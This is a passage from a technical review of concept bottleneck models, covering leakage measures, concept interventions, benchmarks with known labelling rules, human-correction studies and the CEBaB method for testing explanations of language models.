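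The ordinary bottleneck's label predictor receives only the concept scores by design, so the model's whole 3.6-point gap must come from differences between the probe and that predictor. Saralajew and colleagues suggest instead that the gap indicates some dependence on information outside the concepts, though they add that part of it may come from differences in training. Because a gap of 3.6 points can arise without any bypass, the embedding model's 7.2-point gap is weaker evidence of a bypass than its 15.3-point gap.

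A linear probe can also indicate a large bypass where none exists. In the XOR example, a logistic regression on the two concept values would do no better than guessing if all four combinations were equally common. The bypass gap would be 50 points, although q uses only those values. Saralajew and colleagues checked their method by showing that the probe on the embeddings roughly matches the model's own accuracy. This shows that a linear probe is strong enough for the embeddings, but not that it is strong enough for the scores.

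The encoding gap has the same limitation. For the audit's locally constrained model with class-level labels, rounding the scores raised the probe's accuracy from 42.8% to 46.0%. Rounding can't add information, so these gaps measure how much information a linear classifier can use, not how much is present.

### Where the label information enters the scores

Even without a bypass, the scores can carry information about the species that has little to do with the named concepts. Saralajew and colleagues studied how this information enters the scores by varying parts of a common design. They trained every version on class-level concept labels, then used a probe to predict the species from the frozen scores, so no version could bypass the scores.

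The main comparison limited each feature's receptive field, which is how much of the image the feature can cover. In networks called BagNets, every feature depends on a small square patch of the image, whereas a ResNet50 feature can depend on most or all of it.

| Network | Patch behind each feature | Species accuracy of the probe | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 72% | 95.8% |
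| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 43% | 90.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 32% | 84.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 16% | 76.2% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's scores comes from outside a local patch. The best support for this is the change from ResNet50 to BagNet-33, which lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about 5. BagNet-9's result is harder to interpret because its concept accuracy is below the roughly 80% it would get by always answering "absent". Its patches may be too small to show a wing pattern or a beak shape.

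The researchers note that they didn't test every combination of design choices and that replacing the network may change more than the receptive field. They therefore treat the results as evidence about how species information enters the scores, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes to a model's accuracy.

They also note that BagNet-33's 43% is close to the 37.5% that classifiers reach on annotated concepts. The match is loose, because the 37.5% comes from instance-level labels and the 43% from class-level ones. With instance-level training, classifiers reach only 25% on the same model's scores. Both 43% and 25% count as near the 37.5% reference only because the band around it has no stated width.

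Joint training gives cleaner evidence because the network stays the same. Adding the label loss to BagNet-33 raised the probe's accuracy on species from 43% to 55%, even though the scores described the birds less accurately, with concept accuracy falling from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The size of the scores might carry label information too. In an ordinary bottleneck, the score for concept i is a dot product of the image features g and the concept's weights wᵢ:

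sᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖g‖ cos θᵢ

A long feature vector makes many scores more extreme at once, whatever its direction. Fixing both lengths at 1 lowered task accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the lengths carried information about the species. The evidence is weak because concept accuracy barely beat the 80% baseline in any version, and because fixing the lengths also limits every score to between −1 and 1.

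### Measuring leakage as information

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing what a predicted concept reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals. They use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information I(u; y) is the amount by which knowing u reduces it. For concept i, with true value cᵢ and predicted score ĉᵢ, the concepts-task leakage is

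CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the OR example, if the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the uncertainty about the label is 0.81 bits. The true value of concept 1 removes 0.31 bits of it, and the leaking score removes all 0.81, so CTL₁ is about 0.62 even though concept accuracy is 100%.

Interconcept leakage applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

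ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The pairwise measure is positive when the predicted scores for two concepts, such as "red head" and "long beak", carry more information about each other than the true values do. Each measure is averaged over all concepts or all pairs to give one figure for the model.

An older measure comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*. For every pair of concepts, the analyst trains a small neural network to predict the true value of concept j from the model's representation of concept i, and records its AUC as πᵢⱼ(ĉ, c). The oracle impurity score compares these values with those obtained from the true concepts:

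OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. A companion measure, the niche impurity score, tests whether a group of representations that excludes concept j still predicts it. Neither score measures extra information about the label. The oracle score also takes a lot of compute, since it needs 12,432 small networks for 112 concepts.

To compare the measures, Parisini and colleagues gave each model's label predictor the true concept values and recorded how far its accuracy fell short of a predictor trained on those values. CTL's correlation with this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 over eight datasets, and OIS's from −0.06 to 0.82. The results support the paper's claim that CTL systematically outperforms OIS, but not the same claim about the other new measure, ICL, which had a higher correlation than OIS on only five of the eight datasets.

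The paper also treats independently trained bottlenecks with yes-or-no values as free of leakage by construction, and faults OIS for being well above zero on them. This argument works only if leakage is defined to exclude reading a species' whole list from its class-level values.

Leakage fell as Parisini and colleagues raised the weight λ on the concept loss, and it was higher with raw scores than with probabilities. Leakage never reached zero in these models, and the models sometimes failed to learn the label properly when λ was above about 10.

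### A leakage score of almost zero

A model can bypass its concepts completely and still do well on CTL and ICL. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts according to a known rule. They trained four kinds of model on 12 concepts and computed both scores from one training run of each.

| Model | CTL | ICL |
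|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Until a user corrects a concept, the energy-based model predicts the label from an encoding of the image, not from its concept scores. The model appears almost free of leakage, but neither formula includes the label predictor's input, so neither can detect this use of the encoding. A bypass gap could reveal it, as could the loss of accuracy when someone gives such a model its own concept predictions.

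Working through the earlier examples shows what else each measure would miss. The bypass gaps assume a probe that is able to represent q.

| Case | Concept accuracy | Bypass gap | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concepts, label predicted from the image | 100% | Positive if the image gives better label accuracy | 0 |
| OR rule with a leaking score for concept 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.62 for concept 1 |
| XOR rule with both concepts inverted | 0% | 0 | 0 |
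| Species recognised first, then its class-level list copied | High | 0 | Close to 0 |

None of the three would detect the copied list. That takes a test that changes the image, such as SUB or occlusion.

### Is some leakage useful?

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage isn't always harmful. If the concept list is incomplete, an accurate model has to get the missing information from something other than the listed concepts. On this view, some leakage may be necessary for a model to be both accurate and open to correction, provided the extra information stays in the right place.

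The robot results give this some support. The annotators' list covered only six of ten foot types, and 40% of the test robots had one of the others. Before any corrections, the ordinary bottleneck labeled 77.6% of robots correctly, the concept embedding model 85.8%, and a network without concepts about 88%. With a complete list, the two concept models were about equally accurate, so the embedding model's extra capacity helped only when concepts were missing.

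It is less clear that the embedding model recovered the missing concept itself. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar foot types, it told pointy from flat feet with at least 99% accuracy. A probe trained on familiar types was 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The embeddings contained the information, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could hardly use.

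Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the problem this causes. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, although the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If training encodes evidence of spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will also unknowingly change that evidence.

Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign and count CUB among the datasets with incomplete concepts. But they argue that nobody can judge whether leakage is benign without knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the scores still depend on the right visual evidence. This seems the stronger position for anyone who wants an explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument can justify using a model that leaks, but not crediting the resulting accuracy to the concepts.

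### Training against leakage

Moreau and colleagues reduce leakage by adding a version of CTL to the training loss:

[(I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)]²

They estimate the mutual information with smooth density curves so that they can use its gradient in training. Squaring the difference also penalises scores that carry too little information about the label. Their f-CBM model replaces the linear q with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class and adds up the results. With a more flexible q, training should push less hidden information into the scores.

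On news articles with pictures, adding the leakage loss lowered CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and reduced accuracy by 0.2 points. The full model reached a CTL of 0.005 and an accuracy of 97.7%, compared with 98.5% for a network without a bottleneck. ICL also fell, although the loss doesn't target it.

f-CBM lost much more accuracy on 15 bird species from CUB, where it scored 79.3%, compared with 91.3% without a bottleneck. The other bottlenecks in the study scored even lower, at 66.2% to 70.2%. On every dataset, f-CBM had larger concept errors than an independently trained bottleneck. With a larger network on the birds, its errors were more than three times as large (0.273 against 0.081), and its CTL was also higher.

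The leakage scores are low partly because the model was trained on nearly the same quantity that the evaluation measures. The concept labels are similarity scores from pretrained models, and any class information already in them does not count as leakage. The penalty also treats each concept separately, so it would miss two scores that each carry no extra information about the label but together determine it, as the two values do under the XOR rule.

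## Correcting concepts and measuring the effect on the label

Leakage measures describe the information in the concept scores. They don't show what the label predictor q does when a user notices a wrong concept value and replaces it with the right one. An intervention tests this in four steps:

1. p predicts a list of concept values ĉ from the image, and q computes a label from the list.
2. A person, or a program with access to the annotations, chooses a set S of concepts to check.
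3. The true values c_S replace the predictions for those concepts, and all other predictions stay as they are.
4. The same q computes a new label from the mixed list, without the retraining used in the CME study's correction of 32 concepts.

If p misses a woodpecker's red head and q outputs "sapsucker", changing "red head" from 0 to 1 should change the label to "woodpecker". Task accuracy can't show whether this will happen, because in ordinary use q receives only p's predictions and may depend on their quirks. In the earlier OR example, q got every label right by relying on a leaking score of 0.4 for an absent concept. If a person sees that the concept is absent and replaces 0.4 with 0, the label changes from right to wrong.

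Koh and colleagues introduced this test for concept bottleneck models. They stress that it changes a value inside the model, not the bird or the knee itself. The result can therefore support statements such as "if the model had not taken the joint space to be narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis", but not conclusions about what causes arthritis. The test also requires a bottleneck. In their multitask model, the label is not computed from the concept outputs, so editing those outputs does not change the predicted label.

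### What q learned from

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a fixed order. To set the order, they corrected each of the ten findings alone on held-out data and ranked them by how much the predicted severity grade improved. Correcting the top two for every test image lowered the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The independent bottleneck gained the most from corrections. Without them it was slightly worse than the sequential and joint versions, and with all ten findings corrected it was the best. Its q was trained on annotated values, which are what a correction supplies. In the other two versions, q was trained on predictions, which are distributed differently. For example, if p tends to predict 2.2 for bone spurs that radiologists graded 3, q learns to treat 2.2 as severe and is rarely trained on a 3. The independent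 and sequential models train p the same way, so the difference between them comes from q.

Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a weight of only λ = 0.01 on the concepts, which prioritized label accuracy. Its label predictions got slightly worse when they replaced its concept scores with the true values. The scores had drifted away from the findings during training, and q was fitted to those scores. Corrections also didn't help the joint model for birds, which had the same weight, even though its average concept error was lower than that of the independent and sequential models. Low concept error therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will respond to a correction.

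Corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer q for x-rays with a linear one. This happened even in the independent model, where both versions of q learn from true values, and it remains unexplained. Perhaps the grade depends on combinations of findings that only the three-layer q can represent, and this advantage matters little as long as the predicted findings are noisy.

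Corrections on CUB are harder because the q of a sequential or joint model receives raw scores, and nobody knows which raw score means "definitely red". Koh and colleagues set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its training scores and an absent one to the 5th. They suspect that this workaround partly explains why the independent model gained more from corrections. In support of this, a joint model whose q received probabilities, which a corrector could set directly to 0 or 1, responded better to corrections but was less accurate without them.

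### The person who corrects

In these experiments, a program made the corrections by looking up the annotations, which is equivalent to having a person who never makes a mistake. For birds, it corrected concepts in groups, so a single question about wing colour covered every wing-colour concept. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for this reason and because the labels assume that all birds of a species look alike. As a precaution, they marked a concept as present only if the body part was visible in the photograph, but a class-level correction can still give away the species, as in the CME study.

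The x-ray annotations have a milder form of this problem. Radiologists graded most findings only for participants who reached a certain severity in at least one knee at some visit, and researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A corrected value of 0 may therefore reflect the participant's severity grade rather than a radiologist's assessment of that finding.

Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist working with a bottleneck model might do better than either alone, though they say only careful studies with people could establish this. Their reason is that most of the corrected values came from a single reader, while the grade came from two readers, and a third could settle their larger disagreements.

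### Which concept to correct first

Researchers usually report interventions as a curve of accuracy against the number of corrected concepts. Its shape depends heavily on the order of correction. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that, on CUB, correcting 20 randomly chosen concepts lowered the error by less than 4 points, while correcting the 20 whose predictions were most uncertain lowered it by more than 16. Halving the error took 43 random corrections but only 12 chosen by uncertainty. Starting with the concepts that p had predicted worst did even better, but that order requires already knowing the true values.

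Uncertainty alone can waste a question on a concept that doesn't matter for the label. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore give each unchecked concept a score with three terms:

scoreᵢ = α · H(ĉᵢ) + β · |E[q_k(cᵢ = v)] − q_k| − γ · costᵢ

H(ĉᵢ) is the entropy of the predicted concept, which is highest when p gives a probability of 0.5 that the concept is present. q_k is the probability that q currently gives to its top label k, and the second term is the expected change in that probability once the true value v is known. The third term is the effort needed to get an answer, which the researchers set at 1, 3 or 10 for chest x-rays, depending on how hard a finding is to recognise. They tune the three weights on held-out data, then repeatedly ask for the true value of the concept with the highest score.

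This policy beat the best fixed order on the bird, knee and chest datasets, and the best fixed order beat a random one. The size of the advantage is unclear, because the paper reports a gain from five questions of 5–10% in its abstract but 20–25% in its results. An idealised policy that could see the true label did considerably better, so there is room for improvement.

One of the paper's illustrations shows a difficulty with the simulation. For a bird in shadow with closed wings, the policy selects the colour under the tail and the shape of the wing as the concepts to query, because the image doesn't reveal them. A person looking at the same photograph couldn't identify them reliably either, but the program could supply them from the class-level labels. Chauhan and colleagues did no experiments with people.

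Accuracy doesn't always rise steadily along the curve. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that joint bottlenecks with graded scores lose accuracy midway through a series of corrections before recovering, and attributes the dip to leakage. At that point q receives true values for some concepts and leaky scores for the rest, a mixture that didn't occur in its training.

Shi and colleagues used a control to test whether a gain in accuracy depends on correcting the right concepts. They added a fixed amount to the score of every concept labelled as present, then repeated this with the labels shuffled among the concepts, keeping the number of raised scores the same for each image. On CUB, the true labels increased accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%, while the shuffled labels lowered it to 53.5%. On ImageNet, the true labels increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, while the shuffled labels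 lowered it by less than one percentage point. The true labels also made 9.9% of the previously correct predictions on CUB wrong.

In all the studies above, a correction affects a single image. The method in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2024) stores each correction and reuses it when a new image has similar internal features. On altered versions of the CUB photographs, this raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1%. The gain came from a small group of images that resembled earlier mistakes, about 5% of the total judging by these figures, where accuracy rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. The method repairs mistakes in p. Steinmann and colleagues note that if q still gives the wrong label after receiving a correct list, either the concepts are insufficient or q has learned a wrong rule.

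### Robots with a known labelling rule

On real data, it is hard to tell an insufficient list of concepts from a wrong rule, because nobody knows the true rule. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020 and found that 72 of them used CUB. The next most common datasets were a collection of animal photographs (22 papers) and CelebA (21), while the knee x-rays appeared in 6. They describe CUB's annotations as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective, and list CUB among the datasets without a clear use, because correcting a concept such as wing colour does not improve any practical decision.

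Their robot pictures, which also served for the leakage comparison, come with a known rule instead. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and shows either a "Glorp" or a "Drent". There are 7,680 different robots, drawn in varying colours that carry no information about the type. The rule determines the type from the body parts:

s = 6n + 8·(pointy feet) − 3·(knees) − 2·(elbows) − 16.5

P(Glorp) = σ(4.2s)

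Here n counts how many of five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. Each bracket is 1 if the robot has that feature and 0 otherwise. No single feature determines the robot's type, but someone who knew every feature could name the type correctly 99% of the time.

The researchers trained bottlenecks on five sets of concepts:

- The rule's own seven concepts, which are the five features, pointy feet and knees.
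- An incomplete set of 12, as annotators might write it after seeing the training images. It replaces "pointy feet" with six specific foot types, but the test robots have ten.
- The same 12 concepts with labels from CLIP.
- Twelve concepts written by a large language model.
- Twelve single words ranked by CLIP.

They measured the benefit of corrections against a black-box network f that learns the type directly from the image:

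Gain = P[q(corrected concepts) = y] − P[f(x) = y]

A positive gain means the corrected bottleneck outperforms the black box. The researchers chose what to correct by estimating the probability that a check would change the label, and intervened only on robots where it exceeded 20%. The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary bottleneck when every correction is true. The black box reached 88%.

| Concept set | No correction | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
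|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's own concepts | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Incomplete set | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete set, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

### A missing concept and a badly detected one

With the rule's own concepts, the bottleneck scores below the black box before any correction and 4 points above it after every correction. With the incomplete set, it is still about 2 points below after every correction. The scores before correction show only that the second bottleneck is worse than the first. The corrections show that the first was limited by errors in its predicted concepts, while the second lacks concepts it needs to predict the label.

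The first model's main fault is in p. At this resolution, p detects knees no better than chance, and one correction per robot recovers almost all the accuracy that corrections can recover. The second model also detects knees poorly, and it lacks a concept for whether the feet are pointy. For the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar foot type, the true value of all six foot concepts is "absent", so correcting them gives q no information about whether the feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, this model was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of the others. The model with the rule's own concepts scored 93% and 91% on the same two groups.

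Because the rule is known, we can calculate the best score that any q could reach. The seven concepts leave out elbows. A robot with flat feet, no knees and three of the five features has s = 1.5 without elbows and −0.5 with them, so its type depends on a part that q never receives. A robot with pointy feet, knees and two of the five features is just as ambiguous. If all combinations of parts are equally common, these two cases cover 15.6% of robots, and the best guess is right on 55% of them. The limit is then about 93%, close to the corrected bottleneck's 92.0%. For robots whose feet are also unknown, the same calculation gives a limit of about 77%, which is what the model with the incomplete set scored. Its q uses the true values it receives almost as well as possible, and the remaining errors come from the concepts missing from the list.

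The undetectable knees do so much damage because q, which learned from true values as in the independent scheme, gives them a substantial weight. Skirzyński and colleagues then forbade a negative weight on knees, which in effect removed the concept. A practitioner might do the same if knees appeared in both types and p couldn't detect them. Accuracy on the training data fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and accuracy before corrections rose. But correcting every concept now added only 1 to 2 points instead of about 8, and the unconstrained model was more accurate after correction. A constraint that looks harmless, or even helpful, in an ordinary accuracy check can remove most of the benefit of human correction.

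The researchers also tested three designs whose label predictors can receive information beyond the listed concepts. With the incomplete concept set, none of them beat the black box, even after perfect corrections. The concept embedding model contained the missing foot information but made little use of it. In the probabilistic bottleneck, a correction replaces the image-based vector for a concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept that p can't detect, the two learned vectors are almost identical, so the correction discards image information and adds almost none. Learning the incomplete concepts made the energy-based model less accurate. When the researchers removed the concept terms from its training, its accuracy before corrections rose by 8 points.

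Under a second rule, only 12.5% of robots were Drents. With the rule's own concepts, the probabilistic bottleneck labelled every robot a Glorp and was right 87.5% of the time. Correcting one concept per robot did not change its accuracy. The same correction raised the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. The ordinary bottleneck is therefore better for helping an expert catch rare cases, even though it is less accurate before correction.

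### Giving a model its own answers

For the three automated concept sets, supplying true values made the ordinary bottleneck less accurate. Either the values themselves or the act of overwriting the scores might have caused this. To separate the two, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the interventions with the model's own predictions, rounded to "present" or "absent". If p gives "round head" a probability of 0.7, the intervention enters "present". This adds no new information, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing the original score or vector.

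Each cell below gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first with the model's own answers and then with true values. The figures are averages over the three correction budgets and cover only the robots on which the researchers intervened.

| Model | Rule's own concepts | Incomplete set | Incomplete set, labels from CLIP | Written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0 / +25.4 | 0.0 / +27.7 | −11.3 / −14.7 | −7.8 / −7.8 |
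| Concept embedding model | −16.4 / +18.0 | −18.0 / +9.3 | −3.6 / −1.0 | −5.1 / −3.7 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | −15.3 / +3.2 | −17.7 / −6.7 | −13.8 / −9.7 | −17.1 / −15.3 |
| Energy-based model | −11.2 / −1.6 | −6.0 / +3.5 | −44.5 / −43.2 | −42.3 / −42.9 |

The difference between the two figures in a cell is the gain from the correct answer itself. For the embedding model with the rule's own concepts, this gain is 34 points, but overwriting itself cancels almost half of it. With the concepts written by a language model, the gain is close to zero for every design, so supplying the correct answers helps hardly more than repeating what the model already predicted.

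Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that models trained on automated concepts depend on leakage, and that any intervention destroys it. The control shows that these models depend on something in the scores beyond a yes or no, but part of it may not be leakage. Rounding a score of 0.55 to "present" removes information about uncertainty. In the ordinary bottleneck with automated concepts, the rounded answer is also entered as a 5th or 95th percentile, an extreme value that q may seldom have received for several concepts at once. Either way, a user who corrects such a model is likely to make it worse.

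The same thing happened on real data. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on those labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A bottleneck trained on concept labels from CLIP started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after two corrections and ended at 68.8%. On 25 CUB species with the original per-image annotations, the bottleneck trained on human labels rose from 39.6% to 70.6%, while the CLIP version fell from 84.8% to 44.5%. The CUB figures come from a single training run, but the difference between the two models is very large. Choosing by task accuracy before correction would have favoured the CLIP version, which corrections made less accurate.

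### Two correctors who are right 80% of the time

Real correctors make mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, who is right 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) that answers the same questions from a larger image of the robot and was also right about 80% of the time overall. On the rule's own concepts and the incomplete set, the expert achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections bring, and the language model only 11%.

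The whole difference comes from knees. The language model was right about them half the time, which is chance, and made up for it on parts that p already detected well. Knees are also the concept that most often needs correcting. When the researchers exchanged the two correctors' answers about knees and left everything else alone, the results changed places:

| Corrector (rule's own concepts, up to one correction) | Accuracy |
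|---|---|
| None | 84.5% |
| Expert | 88.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% |
| Language model with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% |
| Expert with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% |

Exchanging the answers on any other concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The language model is small and old by current standards, and a newer one might detect the knees. Whichever model is used, a corrector's average accuracy matters less than their accuracy on the concepts that p gets wrong.

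The 4-point gain over the black box assumes a perfect corrector, while the black box gets no help. With the 80% expert, the bottleneck reaches 88.6% after one correction, about level with the black box. It falls to 86.0% when the expert corrects everything, because the expert then overwrites many predictions that were right.

### Sudoku boards and the work saved

The second benchmark measures how much routine checking a model can take over. Each image shows a completed Sudoku board with partly handwritten digits, and the label is whether the board is valid. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. A model may decline to answer when it is unsure, and must be right on 99% of the boards it does label. For the boards it declines, a person checks selected concepts instead of the whole board:

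work saved = share of boards labelled − average share of concepts checked

With legible digits, the ordinary bottleneck saved 79.8% of the work without any checks, while the black box saved 2.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that splitting the task into 27 small rules makes it easier to learn. But the bottleneck's p also had the rows, columns and blocks built into its structure, and the black box did not, so the concept labels may account for only part of the difference.

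Allowing up to three checks per declined board raised the saving to 81.9%, but unlimited checks lowered it to 74.5%. The drop is due to q, whose predictions remained too uncertain to label 42% of the boards it had declined, even with all 27 true values. An invalid board breaks at least two rules, yet q gave boards that broke exactly two an average probability of 0.89 of being valid. A logistic regression adds up evidence, so 25 satisfied rules can outweigh two broken ones, even though under the true rule a single broken rule makes a board invalid.

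Blurring the digits lowered concept accuracy only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but it raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. The work saved without checks fell to 58.8%. If concept errors were independent, about 50% of boards would have had a wrong concept before blurring and 89% after. The errors cluster because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.

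Skirzyński and colleagues say that their benchmarks simplify real tasks and may overstate the accuracy and savings in practice. They intend the benchmarks for diagnosing models, not ranking them, and expect a finding to apply to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it. For example, checking that every mandatory section of a form is filled in has the same all-or-nothing rule as Sudoku. The robots in the benchmarks, however, have clear-cut body parts, so annotators would agree on whether a robot has antennae. The benchmarks can add noise to the labels, but real disagreement about what a concept means is harder to generate.

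### What people do when they can correct a model

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated corrector with 705 people. In one study, participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, a familiar task with rather vague concepts such as "operational tone". In the other, participants told two sparrow species apart, an unfamiliar task with visible concepts such as "striped chest". The researchers picked bird photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the annotations by hand.

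Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The researchers assigned participants to one of four conditions: no help, the model's label alone, the label with six detected concepts, or the same display with the option to click a concept to change it and update the label.

| Condition | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
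| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of help beat no help, and they didn't differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, only the two conditions with concepts were significantly better than no help, but neither was significantly better than the label alone. A participant who always accepted the model's label would have scored 80%, and even the best groups improved little on that.

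Concepts seem to have helped most when the model was wrong about an email. Participants who saw concepts were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. The evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.047), and the condition with editable concepts didn't show a similar significant advantage.

Participants edited concepts sensibly but sparingly. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concept values that disagreed with the annotations and 5% of those that agreed. In the email study, they changed 22% and 9%, as one would expect with vaguer concepts. More than a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. The simulations above assume that a corrector fixes every wrong value they are asked about, but these participants left at least two-thirds of the wrong values unchanged.

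Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks, and especially their interactive part, can help people more than a black box does. Their evidence for the interactive part comes from a comparison that excludes participants in the sparrow task who never edited anything. The remaining participants scored 86%, significantly more than the 79% scored by those who saw only the label (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit may be more attentive to begin with, and the label-only group was not filtered in this way. The researchers acknowledge this and reply, fairly, that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, though attention may help more when the concepts are easy to see. The comparison between the full groups avoids this problem, but it doesn't establish that editing improves on the label alone.

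Editing concepts may also lower people's opinion of the system. In both studies, participants who had changed concepts agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice than participants who saw only the label, although overall trust didn't differ significantly. Looking closely at the concepts may have shown them how often the model got them wrong.

Both tasks had two classes and six concepts. The researchers chose six concepts to keep the display manageable. They expect that with more classes, people would be less sure of their own judgement and so need more help, but would also have many more concepts to check.

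## Testing explanations of language models

Correcting a concept value works only in a model that computes its label from concept values, and few language models do. Researchers usually explain an existing model instead of retraining it with a bottleneck. Texts also rarely have concept annotations like those CUB provides for photographs.

Text is easier to edit than images, though. Bader and colleagues needed an elaborate image-generation procedure to change the colour of a bird's crown, but anyone can change "rude waiter" to "friendly waiter". A tester can then run the model on both versions to measure the effect of the change and compare it with the effect stated in an explanation.

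### Measured effects in CEBaB

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB* from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. They asked crowdworkers to edit a review so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unknown, and to keep everything else the same. An aspect is unknown if the text gives no opinion on it. The full collection has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editing goal.

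The model f predicts the overall rating and outputs a probability for each class. Suppose x is a review and x′ is a version in which one aspect has changed from c to c′. The individual causal concept effect is

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

This is a list with one number for each class. An explanation method E has to estimate it without seeing x′. Its error is the average distance between the claimed and measured effects over N pairs of reviews:

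error = (1/N) Σ dist(f(x′) − f(x), E(x, c → c′))

Abraham and colleagues use three distances. The cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two lists and is 0 if they agree, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. The norm difference depends only on their lengths. The L2 distance is the length of the difference between the two lists, so it depends on both direction and length.

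The measured effect is the change in the model's predicted ratings, not in diners' own ratings. Changing service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but it raised the ratings predicted by BERT, a widely used language model, by 1.42. A faithful explanation of this classifier must give the effect as 1.42 stars, even though that overstates how much service matters to reviewers.

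The toy review in this example comes from the paper, but all the numbers are invented. For "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a classifier outputs probabilities of 0.1 for negative, 0.2 for neutral and 0.7 for positive. After an editor changes the review to describe the lobster as terrible, the probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The measured effect is the change in the probabilities, (0.5, 0.1, −0.6), which has a length of 0.79.

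| Claimed effect | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, −0.4) | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (−0.5, −0.1, 0.6) | 2.00 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| (0.007, −0.011, 0.004) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The first claim has the right direction but is too small. The second has a perfect norm difference although it implies that terrible lobster improves the rating. The third amounts to the food having no effect, yet its L2 distance is only half that of the second.

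### Explanation methods against a sampled review

The simple baseline in CEBaB looks for another real review whose aspect labels match those the edited review should have. It then subtracts f's output for the original review from f's output for the matching review. A classifier predicts the aspect labels, so the baseline doesn't need annotations at test time. The table gives the errors for BERT with five rating classes.

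| Method | How it estimates the effect | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random lists of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Sampled review | Uses a real review with the desired labels | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| Conditional expectation | Subtracts f's average outputs for reviews with the old and new values | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | Fits a logistic regression from aspect labels to f's outputs | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
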